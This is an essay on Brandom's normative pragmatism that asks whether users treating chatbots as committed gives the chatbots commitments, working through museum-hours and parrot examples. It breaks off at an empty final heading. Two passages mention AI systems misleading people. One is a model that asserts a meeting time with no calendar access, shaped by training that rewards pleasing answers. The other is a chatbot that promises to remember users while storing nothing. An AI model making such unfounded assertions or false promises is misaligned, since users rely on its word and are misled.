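# Whether treating an AI system as committed makes it committed

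## Commitments, and how being treated as committed might create them

In the philosophy of language, a commitment is what a speaker takes on by making a claim or a promise. Someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn has to mow it. Someone who claims that the lawn is wet has to stand by the claim, give reasons if anyone asks, and accept whatever follows from it. Philosophers disagree about where such commitments come from. A familiar answer is that the speaker is committed because she meant to bind herself, or because she believes what she said. Normative pragmatists think she is committed because other people treat her as committed and are prepared to hold her to it, much as two people are married because their community treats a certain ceremony as marrying them.

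The American philosopher Robert Brandom worked out the most detailed version of this view, first in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later in several other books. Most of his examples concern human speakers, but many people now treat language models in much the way he describes. They take a model's word for things, ask it for reasons, and complain when it goes back on what it told them. If such treatment creates commitments, the models may already have some.

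A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage. A chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's mailbox, to carry out a task over many steps.

Researchers disagree about how to describe what goes on inside these systems. Some credit the models with human-like capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching, a dispute that *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The pragmatist approach is appealing partly because it starts with what people do with a model's sentences, so it might not require that dispute to be settled first. Whether it can do without an account of the model's internal workings is a large part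 of the question.

### Commitment and entitlement

In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom treats asserting as a kind of move, like bidding at cards or castling in chess. He explains the move with a toy game in which each player has a box of the sentences she is prepared to assert. A player asserts a sentence by putting it in her box, and the contents of the box are her score.

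So far this only sorts sentences. On Brandom's account, it becomes a game of asserting things when putting one sentence in the box can oblige a player to put in others. A player who asserts "The swatch is red" ought also to have "The swatch is colored" in her box. She is committed to it even if she has never thought about it, and even though nobody throws her out of the game for leaving it out. A commitment is whatever a claim or promise binds a person to, including what follows from it, whether or not the person notices.

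The consequences matter because they let the other players learn something further about her from what is in the box. Brandom allows that a person might have the odd belief from which nothing follows, such as that cows look goofy. But if everything in the box were like that, the other players would have no reason to think of it as holding her beliefs.

Players also ask each other what justifies their claims. Asking "How do you know?" would be pointless if everyone who made a claim were automatically justified in making it. A player who is justified in a commitment, by the standards of the practice, has a different status called entitlement. A gambler who insists that the next spin will come up red is committed to that claim but not entitled to it. According to Brandom, part of asserting something is granting that others may, at least in some circumstances, ask for one's reasons.

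In this vocabulary, two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green". A person can still be committed to both, since people often contradict themselves, but they are then entitled to neither.

Commitment and entitlement are not the same as obligation and permission, although Brandom drew the parallel in 1994. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, points out that whoever has an obligation to do something also has permission to do it, but a person can be committed without being entitled. Laurier's example is a man who is committed to killing his neighbour because he said he would. It is hard to believe that this gives him a reason to do it, at least in the sense in which an entitlement gives one a reason. Laurier also doubts whether commitment, taken by itself, is a properly normative notion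 at all. Even without that doubt, the example shows that a commitment amounts to much less than a duty. The idea that a language model has commitments is therefore easier to accept, but also less exciting, than the idea that it has duties.

Whether a claim is true is separate from whether the speaker is committed or entitled to it. A traveller who reads out yesterday's timetable may be entitled to a claim that is false today, and someone who guesses wildly may be right without being entitled to the claim. Brandom wants his theory to allow claims to be assessed for both entitlement and truth, and he argues that it can even if commitments and entitlements are "creatures of individual and communal attitudes." The claim that a swatch is red is about the swatch, not anyone's opinion of it. So even if treating a speaker as committed can make her committed, it cannot make what she said true.

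### Status and attitude

Brandom calls commitments and entitlements deontic statuses, meaning standings in a practice that consist in being bound or permitted. Treating someone as having such a status is a normative attitude. His theory has a different verb for each way a person can be involved with a commitment. Suppose a guest tells her host that she will bring dessert next time. By saying so she *undertakes* a commitment, which means she makes it proper for others to treat her as having it. The host *attributes* the commitment to her, and shows it by not buying a dessert. When she later stops at the bakery to buy it, she *acknowledges* the commitment, that is, she treats herself as committed. If she forgets, she does not acknowledge the commitment, but she still has it.

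Attitudes in this sense show in what people do. A host who thanks the guest warmly for her offer but then quietly buys a cake has attributed little commitment to her.

A status can depend on attitudes without simply being an attitude. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) borrows an illustration from Brandom's later work. A man may think himself a good chess player, but he has the standing of one only if other people, whose judgement of chess he respects, take him to be good at it. If they don't, he ought to revise his opinion of himself. His standing depends entirely on attitudes, yet he can still be wrong about it. When a community's attitudes create a standing in this way, they *institute* it.

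Treating someone as committed includes being ready to respond when she falls short. A response that punishes or rewards a performance is a sanction, which can be material or normative. Material sanctions, such as a fine, a bonus or a slap, hurt or benefit the person directly. Normative sanctions change what she is entitled to do. For example, a footballer who is sent off may no longer play, though he has not been injured. People can face both kinds of sanction for the claims they make. Sparrow and Flenady mention the speaker whom others informally exclude from later discussions of a subject, and the professional who faces formal punishment for an egregious error. The exclusion is a normative sanction because the speaker loses the authority to have her word taken. The distinction matters for machines because people can stop taking a language model's word, even though it is hard to say what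 would count as fining one.

### A museum on a Monday

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether an art museum is open on Mondays, and the chatbot answers that it is. She takes this as an assertion and begins to keep score, Brandom's term for tracking who is committed and entitled to what as a conversation goes on.

She enters the claim on the model's score along with its consequences. The model is now committed to the claims that the museum is not closed on Mondays and that a visitor can get in on at least one weekday. Some consequences depend on what else the scorekeeper accepts. If she knows that the museum café keeps the same hours as the galleries, she will also count the model as committed to the café being open on Mondays, even though nobody mentioned it. A user who knows nothing about the café will not add that commitment. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom stresses that every scorekeeper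 works out what others are committed to partly from her own premises, so two honest scores for the same speaker can differ.

She also keeps track of what the claim that the museum is open on Mondays rules out. It rules out "The museum opens only from Tuesday to Sunday", but not "The museum closes early on Mondays" or "The east wing is shut on Mondays". If the model later drafts an itinerary for her and advises against Monday because the museum will be closed, her record of its commitments will contain two that are incompatible. She can't remove one just because she prefers the other. She can ask which one the model stands by, and until it answers, she would be unwise to buy a train ticket based on either.

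Entitlement to a claim can change while the commitment to it stays the same. The table tracks the user's score for one claim, that the museum is open on Mondays, through a challenge and three possible replies.

| What happens | Is the model committed to the claim? | Is it entitled to the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model answers that the museum is open on Mondays | Yes | Yes, by default |
| The user objects that a guidebook gives the hours as Tuesday to Sunday | Yes | In doubt until the model replies |
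| Reply A: the model repeats the claim and offers no source | Yes | No |
| Reply B: the model links to a notice on the museum's own site announcing new Monday hours | Yes | Yes, and on better grounds than before |
| Reply C: the model apologises and tells her that the museum is closed on Mondays | No, it is now committed to the opposite | The question now concerns the new claim |

The "by default" in the top row reflects ordinary conversation, in which people don't ask for reasons at every sentence. Brandom's scorekeepers likewise let a claim stand until someone has grounds to question it. Those grounds have to be real. When the user cites the guidebook, she makes an assertion of her own, and someone can ask her how old the guidebook is.

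Default entitlement can be undeserved, and with language models it often is. In a case close to this one, *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that states that a meeting is at 3 PM when it has no access to anyone's calendar. The paper classes the output as an assertion, with the commitments that assertions carry, made without access to any justification. It traces the habit to a training method that rewards answers people like. In the scorekeeper's terms, the model has a commitment but lacks the entitlement from the start, though a user who knows nothing about the calendar will treat it as entitled by default. The museum model may be slightly better off if it cannot look anything up but learned from many old web pages that listed Monday hours, because those pages give its claim some support. Laurier complains that Brandom uses "entitle" both for a consideration that merely counts in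 favour of a claim and for one that settles the matter. Old web pages are the weaker sort, since museums change their hours.

The user then tells a friend that the museum is open on Mondays. She has now committed herself to the claim, and if the friend asks how she knows, she can reply that the chatbot told her. This kind of reply is acceptable when the informant is a person. The informant then has to justify the claim, and the friend can go and ask them. This works because someone ultimately has to answer for the claim.

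Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that there may be nobody who is responsible for what a chatbot says. He stresses that a speaker's obligations are to particular people. A woman who assures her neighbour that a bank opens on Sundays must answer to him, and not to people in general, for being right and for having had good grounds to say so. He imagines a home assistant that gives the wrong starting time for a film. The user objects, and the assistant apologises. The time was right for Hong Kong, but the user is in Amsterdam, and the assistant promises to be more careful in future. The exchange has a claim, a challenge, a withdrawal and a new promise in the right order, but nobody who clearly owes the user anything. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

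### The argument and where it may fail

With this vocabulary the argument is short.

1. People's attitudes institute commitments: a speaker has a commitment because others attribute it to her and hold her responsible for it.
2. Users attribute commitments to language models and hold the models responsible for them.
3. So language models have commitments.

On this argument, the commitments would belong to the models themselves. This differs from the suggestion that a machine speaks only on someone else's behalf. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), for instance, discuss how people can use AI systems to produce "proxy assertions" for human agents, much as a spokesman's words can commit a company. The conclusion does not imply that models are conscious, have rights, or are entitled to the claims they make.

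Löhr comes closest to making this argument in print. He thinks that users cannot help describing a chatbot's output as statements, promises and requests, since no other vocabulary is available, and that these words bring commitments and entitlements with them. He also thinks that proxies fail to close the gap and that the chatbot itself is the best candidate for the responsibility. But he does not conclude that users create a chatbot's commitments by treating it as committed. Instead, he offers a choice between broadening the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots and conceding that chatbots do not really speak, and he prefers to broaden the concept. Someone who accepted the argument above would not need to choose. If attributing commitments to chatbots and holding them responsible were enough to create commitments, users would have created them already, and there would be no gap for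 a broader concept to fill.

The argument can go wrong in four places, and one of them is *which attitudes count*. "Others attribute it to her" could mean that they do attribute it or that it would be proper for them to, and the premise is much bolder on the first reading. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, objects to the whole idea that attitudes institute norms. He argues that everything Brandom says about normative attitudes can be restated in terms of people's dispositions to behave, and that the theory then has no way to distinguish a norm from a regularity. On that view, users who treat a model as committed only create a pattern in their own conduct. If the objection works, the same is true of people who treat each other as committed, so it is a reason to give up the theory rather than to keep it for humans and withhold it from machines.

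It is also unclear *whose attitudes count*. The chess player's standing came from people whose judgement he respected, but one disappointed tourist is not obviously a community. The company that runs the chatbot may not treat its answers as anyone's commitments, and the museum doesn't know about the conversation. Brandom's later work also requires recognition to be mutual, so the model would have to recognise its users as well as be recognised by them.

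Most of the published criticism concerns what the target must be able to do. Sparrow and Flenady start from Brandom's view that asserting is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and add that no one can hold a machine responsible. They conclude that machines cannot assert anything, and that machine outputs give us no reason to believe anything until a human accepts responsibility for them. On their view, responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and these require an expressive face and body; they ask what it would be for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this account of responsibility is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would support their argument equally well.

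Sparrow and Flenady's argument would work somewhat less well against a pragmatist. If responsibility is a standing that people confer by holding each other responsible, one cannot assume that machines lack it, but has to show that the attempt to hold a machine responsible fails. The point about remorse is meant to show this, and it has some force where the response is blame or punishment. It has less force where the response is to stop taking a speaker's word, which is one of Sparrow and Flenady's own examples of how people deal with bad claims and does not seem to require the speaker to have a face.

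*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different standard for commitment. It argues that a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend or for which anyone can hold it responsible, and that responsibility lies with the person who operates the system and interprets its output. The point about defending is doubtful for current chatbots, which will keep defending the claim about Paris when challenged. The paper's deeper reason is that commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states. That may be true, but Brandom's account doesn't support it, because he hopes to explain beliefs in terms of commitments and so cannot require that the beliefs exist first.

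A more awkward objection for the pragmatist accepts that users treat the model as committed. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), the outputs of language models trigger scorekeeping by human beings, but the models keep no score themselves. They supply candidate moves, and people decide what the moves are worth. Two chess players similarly track a bishop's position, and nobody thinks that the bishop is committed to anything. To have commitments of its own, a model presumably has to do some of what the players do. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, accepts that test and thinks that an AI system could pass it. On his account, any system that can offer reasons and ask others for theirs has a place among reasoners, however complex its neural network may be. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a system must do to count as a participant.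 The museum model can draw the consequences of its claim, withdraw it under challenge and ask the user how old her guidebook is. It is harder to tell whether the model is keeping score or only producing the sentences a scorekeeper would produce, and a single conversation may not show which.

Finally, the argument depends on whether users hold the attitudes at all. Löhr is right that people have no other words for what chatbots do, but that doesn't show that they hold these attitudes, since people also complain that a car refuses to start. An attribution has to show in what users do, and much of what they do with a model fits other descriptions. They may be predicting it by treating it as though it had beliefs, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance, or they may be playing along, as people do with a character in a story. Suppose the tourist finds the door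 locked on Monday morning. She might type "You told me it was open!" and expect an answer, in which case she seems to be holding the model to its word. She might just as easily look up opening hours somewhere else from then on, either instead or as well, which is no more than she would do with a barometer that kept getting the weather wrong.

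## When does taking something to be so make it so?

If users do hold chatbots to their word, whether the chatbots are then committed depends on what sort of thing a commitment is. Some things are so as soon as enough people take them to be so, and others are not. Brandom draws this contrast early in *Making It Explicit*. One of his examples is greeting among the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific coast of Canada. If the Kwakiutl all treat a certain gesture as a proper greeting, it is one, and Brandom thinks it makes no sense to suppose that they might collectively be wrong. He takes the same view of who is married in a particular community. But everybody could be wrong forever about whether the universe has enough mass to collapse one day under its own gravity, because people chose only what the word "mass" means, not how much mass there is.

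### Imposition, and whether a community can be wrong

To explain how people can make something a greeting or a marriage, Brandom borrows an idea from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist. Pufendorf thought that the physical world is complete without ranks, offices, rights or prices, and that intelligent beings add these to it by what he called imposition. A man is a magistrate because other people have given him that position, which carries both permissions and duties, and not because of anything about his body.

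Brandom agrees that norms come from people, but he rejects a claim that a physicalist might add, that a complete description of every particle would leave out nothing real. Marchettoni thinks the theory's crucial move is to hold that people's assessments produce norms but cannot themselves be described in purely physical terms.

If people impose norms, the community might seem to have final authority over all of them. Crispin Wright defended such a view in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980). A single speaker can misuse a word, because others can correct her. But no one can correct the community as a whole, so on Wright's view there is no standard that it could fail to meet.

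Brandom accepts that a community's verdict settles what counts as a greeting, but not how concepts such as mass apply. If the community's verdict settled every use of "mass", its members could not all be wrong about the fate of the universe. He also doubts that communities give verdicts at all, because it is individual people who assent and object, and they seldom all agree. A defender of Wright may reply that the experts speak for everyone, but an expert is someone with authority, and authority is one of the things the view was supposed to explain.

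In *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, Fossen argues that Brandom concedes too much to communities even about greetings. People often greet their superiors differently from their equals, and they can argue about whether they should. They also argue about who can marry, as in the controversy over gay marriage. According to Fossen, a community is beyond correction about a convention only if none of its other commitments bear on it. It makes no difference which hand people raise unless they already have some reason to prefer one. So others can dispute the claim that a matter is conventional, including the claim that it is simply up to users whether chatbots have commitments.

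### Which side a model's commitments fall on

Anyone who says a chatbot is committed to something assumes that chatbots can have commitments, and also has a view about what the chatbot's claim commits it to. The second of these is easier to classify.

Suppose a chatbot tells a cook that her pan is pure copper. Copper melts at about 1,085 °C, so the chatbot is committed to the pan's melting at that temperature. If all its users believed that copper melts at 500 °C, they would be wrong about what the chatbot is committed to. Their habits help to settle which metal the word "copper" refers to, but not the temperature at which that metal melts. What follows from a claim therefore doesn't depend on what people believe follows from it, whether a person or a program made the claim.

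Whether a chatbot can be committed at all seems to depend on what people accept, as marriage does. Companies can owe money only because legislatures made them capable of it. But there are limits to what people can impose. Every Ascension Day, the doge of Venice used to drop a ring into the Adriatic and declare the sea wedded. The Venetians could hardly have been wrong about whether he had performed the ceremony properly, but any who believed that the sea now had a spouse's duties would have been wrong, because the sea couldn't act on them. A company, through its officers, can at least pay a debt for the reason that it owes it.

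Fossen considers an even less promising candidate, a pile of bricks. A bricklayer treats bricks as things that may be brown or suitable for a wall but cannot be entitled to anything. People performing a ritual, however, might ascribe beliefs and intentions to bricks, and Fossen doesn't rule out that the bricks would then count as participants. He says this depends on whether treating them as participants is appropriate on some interpretation of the ritual, so treating them that way is not enough by itself.

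For language models, the most plausible answer is mixed. People may have some freedom to decide what being capable of commitment requires, but whether a given model meets those requirements is a matter of fact. Similarly, a country can set its voting age at eighteen and can't easily be mistaken about that rule, but it can be mistaken about a particular voter's age. In a 2010 paper that Marchettoni cites, Brandom lists six practices that any potential interlocutor must display, and he allows that a digital computer or an extraterrestrial might display them. If he is right, people who treat a program as committed when it can't do these things make the same kind of mistake as officials who let a twelve-year-old vote. They could relax the requirements for commitment instead, but if they relax them far enough, "committed" may come to mean very little.

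### Actual attitudes and proper ones

On page 626 of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom calls norms creatures of ours, but he warns that we cannot replace talk of statuses with talk of the attitudes people actually adopt, or of regularities in how they adopt them. We can replace it only with talk of the "proprieties" that govern adopting and changing those attitudes. Hearers who treat a speaker as committed therefore don't make her committed unless it is proper for them to treat her that way.

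This is a difficulty for the argument that language models have commitments, because that argument starts from what users do. On the qualified theory, it would have to start from what users *properly* do, and even large surveys of their habits don't establish that.

Brandom uses an example from eighteenth-century Britain to show that a person can undertake a commitment without knowing it. A man who took "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer had thereby joined the army. Disguised officers offered the coin in taverns, apparently out of goodwill, to men who had drunk all their own money, and the men learned what they had done when they sobered up. Fossen recounts the philosopher Robert Pippin's objection that most of us would deny that such a man was truly committed. Pippin thought that the practice illegitimately counted taking the coin as a commitment, and that Brandom had no way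 to say so, because for Brandom "appropriate" just means appropriate by the standards of the existing practice.

Fossen replies that the theory doesn't oblige anyone to accept the recruiters' view of the practice, since other people can interpret it too. Perhaps neither the officers nor the recruits privately think the coin binds anybody, but they all keep up the pretence and expect a man to be punished if he fails to appear. Fossen calls a practice *farcical*, in the eyes of a particular scorekeeper, if its participants act as though it created genuine commitments and the scorekeeper thinks it does not.

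The word "proper" gives the theory room for criticism, but it also opens the theory to an objection from Gideon Rosen, which Kiesselbach (2012) sets out in *Constructing Commitment* before trying to answer it. If being committed is being properly treated as committed, the theory still has to explain what makes the treatment proper. Rosen compares the theory to the statement that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correct to attribute it to Vermeer. That statement is true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a painting is authentic. With a painting, one can try to find out who painted it. The pragmatist has no corresponding fact to offer about a commitment, at least none that holds independently of how people treat one another.

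### Whether dispositions are all there is

One might try to escape the circle by describing the attitudes without "proper", "correct" or any other normative word. Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2003 that this also fails, using an example that Salis reports in *Implicit Norms* (2019). John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma attributes commitments to him. In purely behavioural terms, this can only mean that she becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances. She later punishes him. He may have violated a commitment to "that's not blue", or one to "that's not grue", where "grue" is a word philosophers invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Emma's behaviour fits both, along with infinitely many other rules. Brandom himself calls this the gerrymandering problem and uses it against people who identify norms with regularities.

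Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the museum is open on Mondays, then tells her that it is closed, and she clicks the thumbs-down button. She may be objecting to the contradiction, the original error, or her lost day out. Ten million clicks could show much more about what annoys people, but they would still fit more than one rule.

Hattiangadi also considers using normative words to describe Emma and John after all. If Emma can perceive what John is committed to, his commitments must already exist for her to perceive, which Brandom denies because he thinks people create them. Alternatively, the commitments might depend on how we, as readers, interpret the pair. But then the norms depend on our explicit judgements about them, whereas Brandom wants explicit judgements to come last. He wants to begin with creatures that have no concepts, whose practice already contains norms before anyone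 can state them.

Marchettoni reaches a similar conclusion by trying to write down the dispositions. He imagines a stream of cars whose drivers express disapproval only by sounding their horns. One could list the conduct that makes each driver honk, such as another car's attempt to overtake, without using any normative words. Brandom's defence is that many sanctions are purely normative, like sending a footballer off. So Marchettoni adds a community in which everyone has to perform a task from set A. A member who fails has to perform one from set B, then one from set C, and only after that does anyone punish her outright. He describes the members as having first-order dispositions to do tasks and to behave in certain ways towards each other, and second-order dispositions to change the first-order ones in response to how others have performed. On this account, keeping score on someone means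 having the right second-order dispositions.

He extends this to language. For a speaker j, the meaning of a sentence φ is a group of five sets, which he writes ⟨C, E, I, A, P⟩:

- C contains the inferences from φ that preserve commitment.
- E contains the inferences from φ that preserve entitlement.
- I contains the sentences incompatible with φ.
- A contains the states of affairs that φ can correctly report.
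- P contains the actions to which asserting φ commits the speaker.

The consequences the tourist drew from the museum's opening on Mondays would belong in C, and the claims it ruled out would belong in I. Since speakers differ, each has her own five sets. When she talks to someone else, she uses her sets to form expectations about what he will say, and she revises those expectations when he surprises her.

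Writing in 2014, Marchettoni draws two conclusions. The first is that there are no objective norms that different speakers share. Speakers have only their own dispositions, and without rules there is no puzzle about how anyone follows them. The second is that it should be possible in principle to write a procedure for an agent that displays rational behaviour, because a disposition is just a pairing of situations with responses, and a machine can carry out any procedure that consists of orderly steps. A chatbot that withdraws a claim when challenged, and then stops relying on it for the rest of the conversation, already behaves somewhat as his second-order dispositions require.

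### What the replies save

Salis thinks Hattiangadi has misunderstood sanctions. He calls material sanctions, such as a blow with a stick, external, and normative ones, such as exclusion from a weekly festival, internal. He argues that internal sanctions need not rest on external ones. Even a blow is more than a physical event if the person striking had expectations of the person struck, and the person struck can respond to those expectations. Emma and John therefore know what she punished him for, and only an observer who refuses to take part finds it impossible to say. Salis relies here on Joseph Heath's reconstruction of Brandom's first chapter. In *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, Heath counts that chapter among the most unsatisfactory parts of the book.

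This seems right about Emma and John, but it assumes that both belong to the practice, which is exactly what is in dispute with a chatbot. The user who clicked the thumbs-down button knows what she was objecting to, but it doesn't follow that she punished anybody. Salis also gives up on explaining norms in non-normative terms, pointing out that causal explanations also depend on notions nobody has managed to reduce, such as necessity. That is a fair point, but it gives the pragmatist little guidance about new kinds of speaker.

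Appealing to internal sanctions doesn't refute Marchettoni's argument either, since he designed the three sets of tasks to cover them. A better answer is that one could know exactly what makes each driver sound her horn and still not know whether she was right to. Knowing how other drivers react to her horn wouldn't settle that either. Marchettoni would presumably say that there is nothing further to know. But he concedes that one needs normative words to describe the honking as a sanction, and people who argue about whether a driver deserved it take themselves to be arguing about something. He has shown that one can describe their behaviour without taking sides, but not that there is nothing for them to be right or wrong about.

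Kiesselbach replies to Rosen that the circle is real but harmless, using paper money as his example. A dollar note has value because many people are disposed to exchange it for goods. One person's valuing it would not be enough, since she can buy only if somebody will sell. The note's value in turn makes it appropriate for each person to value it. People can also get values wrong, as someone would if they thought a new Rolls-Royce was worth $1,000. In a shorter essay, *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, Kiesselbach adds that this would be a mistake whether or not anybody noticed. So money works in a circle, but the explanation of how it works is not circular.

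Kiesselbach thinks theorists also take part in the practices they describe. Suppose an economist writes that a note is worth one loaf of bread, in a market where everyone else thinks it is worth two. People will rush to trade with her at that rate, and she can't reasonably turn them away by saying she was only describing the note's value. Kiesselbach thinks that calling an attitude proper is similar, because it displays one's own attitude and so helps to make the attitude proper. On this view, a philosopher who calls a chatbot committed is adding her own attribution to those of its users, not just reporting theirs, and ought to be prepared to hold the chatbot to its word herself.

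This is a good answer to Rosen about value, but it applies less clearly to chatbots, because a banknote has its value without doing anything. Kiesselbach anticipates the complaint that giving an object a normative status is odd, and offers a version without banknotes, in which unusually honest people keep a mental score of how much they each have. But those people keep the score themselves, and critics doubt that a language model can do that.

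Kiesselbach requires more of a speaker than of a banknote. He says we should not call something that emits sounds a speaker unless we are prepared to give it some authority over how we use words. Chatbots meet this condition fairly easily, since people ask them what "escrow" means and then use the word accordingly. But a speaker must also be able to take part in our practices, such as trading goods and bringing cups of tea. Kiesselbach imagines a Martian that knows the location of every particle on and around the Earth. It may be able to predict what people will say about meanings and quote their dictionaries, but unless it can take part in these practices, there is a sense in which it doesn't know what the words mean. A language model that only continued text would be much like the Martian. A chatbot that answers questions and accepts corrections at least takes part in conversation, and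 an agent that can order tea takes part in a little more of what people do.

Fossen deals with the circle by denying that attitudes ever produce a status that simply exists from then on. Each participant distinguishes what people take themselves to be committed to from what they are really committed to. She draws this distinction from her own perspective, and has to accept that others may draw it differently, even about her. Fossen thinks that "instituting" a status means no more than this. He likens the practice to the *agon*, the contest of ancient Greece, because the contestants also compete over what counts as doing well, with no umpire to decide. This avoids defining "proper" in terms of itself, but it also means that nobody can say whether a model is committed except as a party to the argument.

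The replies successfully defend the idea that commitments arise from the way people treat one another, but none of them shows that being treated as committed is enough. For Kiesselbach, the attitudes have to interact and converge. For Salis, the parties already have to share a practice. Fossen leaves every attribution open to challenge. The replies support the bold version of the first premise, on which actual attitudes suffice whatever they are, only for things like greetings, and Fossen gives good reasons to doubt it even there.

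### If millions of users agree

Suppose a chatbot ends millions of conversations by promising to remember what the user told it, although its developer built it to store nothing. Most users count on the promise and complain when the chatbot doesn't remember what they said.

If commitments were like Kwakiutl greetings, the chatbot would be committed because its users treat it as committed. An engineer who denied this would be making the same mistake as a tourist who denies that a local gesture is a greeting. The chatbot would stop being committed if the users lost interest. This version of the theory makes commitment far too easy to acquire.

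On Kiesselbach's account, users' attitudes have to affect one another, so a large number of users treating a chatbot as committed is not enough to make it so. Attitudes to money do affect one another, because buyers and sellers meet and a person who values a note oddly soon finds out. If a million people each privately treasured a pebble, pebbles would not become money. Most of these users talk to the chatbot alone and never discuss with each other what it promised them. However, users do complain to each other in public, and this might create a general expectation about how far to rely on a chatbot's "I'll remember", though people may come to expect very little from it.

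If only proper attributions count, the users' agreement is some evidence that the chatbot is committed, but it doesn't explain what makes their attitude proper. The chatbot's lack of memory doesn't settle whether the attitude is proper, since a guest who forgets her promise to bring dessert is still committed to bringing it. There would be a stronger case against commitment if the chatbot couldn't treat anything as following from its promise, even during the conversation. For example, it might promise to remember a user's allergy but fail to connect that promise to her question about whether to mention the allergy again next time.

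If Marchettoni is right, we can only compare the chatbot's dispositions with those of people who make promises. A person who has made a promise usually behaves differently the next time the two parties meet. This chatbot cannot, so its dispositions differ from a person's in exactly the respect that matters to the promise.

Fossen would not add up the attributions. Each user has to answer for her own, and the engineer can call the whole practice farcical, perhaps because the developer chose the phrase to bring people back. A user may reply that she relied on the promise and that the chatbot understood her when she told it so. They would then have to argue about what the chatbot can do and who benefits from the phrase. The number of people who believed the promise might come up, but it would not help the user's case, just as it would not have helped the recruiting officers in the taverns to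 point out how many men had taken the shilling.

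## The parrot and the thermometer as tests of cheap status

Whether a chatbot can be committed depends on what it would have to be able to do. Brandom's answer starts by comparing people who report what they see with things that only react to it. *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* describes a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees something red, and a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. Both are reliable responders, meaning that they regularly produce the right signal in the right circumstances. A thermometer is one too, and so in a way is a lump of iron, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. Brandom thinks that none of them reports anything.

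### What the parrot lacks

Brandom takes his account of the difference between the parrot and a human speaker from Wilfrid Sellars, an earlier American philosopher. A response counts as a claim only if it has a role in giving and asking for reasons. Understanding it means being able to tell, in practice, what follows from it and what it follows from. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's colored", or as ruling out "That's green". A listener can make all these connections, so the squawk may be useful to her even though it means nothing to the bird. Brandom calls it easy but uninformative to say that the difference is awareness, because "aware" here just means that the speaker understands what she is saying, and that is what needed explaining.

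The ability doesn't have to show up in words. A shopper who wants a green jersey and silently puts back a scarlet one has drawn an inference. But she could not have the concept of red without other concepts, because understanding "red" partly consists in connecting it with "scarlet", "green" and "colored". Brandom concludes that no language could consist entirely of reports like the parrot's. In an interview with Frápolli and Wischin (2019), *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*, he applied a similar standard to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one. Brandom called this a vocal game but not really a verbal one, since neither of them can say that anything is the case.

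Brandom's parrot is imaginary and has a single trick. Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years with a real grey parrot called Alex, and reported that he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes. It would take experiments to establish whether Alex also understood that a red key isn't a green one. If he did, that would count in his favour on Brandom's test, regardless of his species.

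Brandom also gives the example of a two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but does not act on it. Her sentence is good English and might be true. But if she goes back to her blocks and isn't surprised when her father sits down to lunch, nothing seems to follow, for her, from what she said. This adds something to the parrot example because a claim has consequences for what to do as well as what to say. Her father will probably check the kitchen anyway, as he would if a smoke alarm went off. He may also answer her as though she had meant it, since adults teach children to talk partly by treating them as speakers already. But he won't accuse her of inconsistency for staying where she is.

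### Two ways in which commitment could be too cheap

Critics who say the pragmatist makes commitment too easy to acquire may have either of two worries. One is that if being treated as committed is enough, then anything people choose to treat that way is committed, including parrots and thermometers. The other is that if producing the right responses is enough, then anything that produces them is committed, even if it only imitates a speaker. A theory could avoid one of these problems and still have the other.

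Suppose the dyers in a village take a parrot's word about colours. They consult it when they disagree, give it less seed when it makes a mistake, and ignore it for a week after a bad one. If people's actual attitudes were enough to create a commitment, the parrot would be committed to every colour it had called out. On Brandom's test it isn't committed to any of them, because the dyers do all the reasoning. They infer that a red cloth isn't green, notice when the parrot has called the same cloth both, and decide which call to keep. So on this test, people's attitudes alone can't make something committed.

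The parrot example is much less useful for questions about behaviour. It shows that a reliable signal isn't enough, but people who worry about chatbots don't think reliable signals are all that chatbots produce. A system that drew the right consequences, noticed incompatible claims and gave reasons when asked would have everything that Brandom says the parrot lacks, so anyone who thinks it might still be a mere imitation needs a different argument.

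The test is also a problem for the argument that users give chatbots commitments. That argument starts from the premise that people's attitudes institute commitments, but the test adds a condition that the thing being treated as committed must meet itself. The dyers can treat the parrot's word as final without the parrot knowing that red things aren't green. *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments*, which answers Brandom's doubts about whether a program could use language, describes the condition in more detail. A language user must itself treat some inferences as correct and others as incorrect, through the way it demands, gives and accepts justification.

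Brandom can reply that treating an inference as correct is itself a normative attitude. Commitments would then still depend entirely on attitudes, but on the speaker's as well as the audience's. This seems a fair way to defend the theory, but it doesn't support the short argument about chatbots, since users can't give a chatbot attitudes just by having attitudes towards it.

A community's attitudes can make a baby a debtor without making a parrot the author of a claim. A defender of the short argument might point out that people can have some statuses without being able to do anything about them. A newborn baby can inherit a house and owe tax on it, because a guardian will pay, and the debt is settled whoever sends the money. Perhaps the dyers could appoint a guardian for the parrot too. But if somebody asked how the parrot knew that the cloth was red, the guardian would have to answer, and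 would have to withdraw the claim if the answer was bad, so the claim would effectively be the guardian's.

### A thermometer, a parrot and a chatbot on a cold morning

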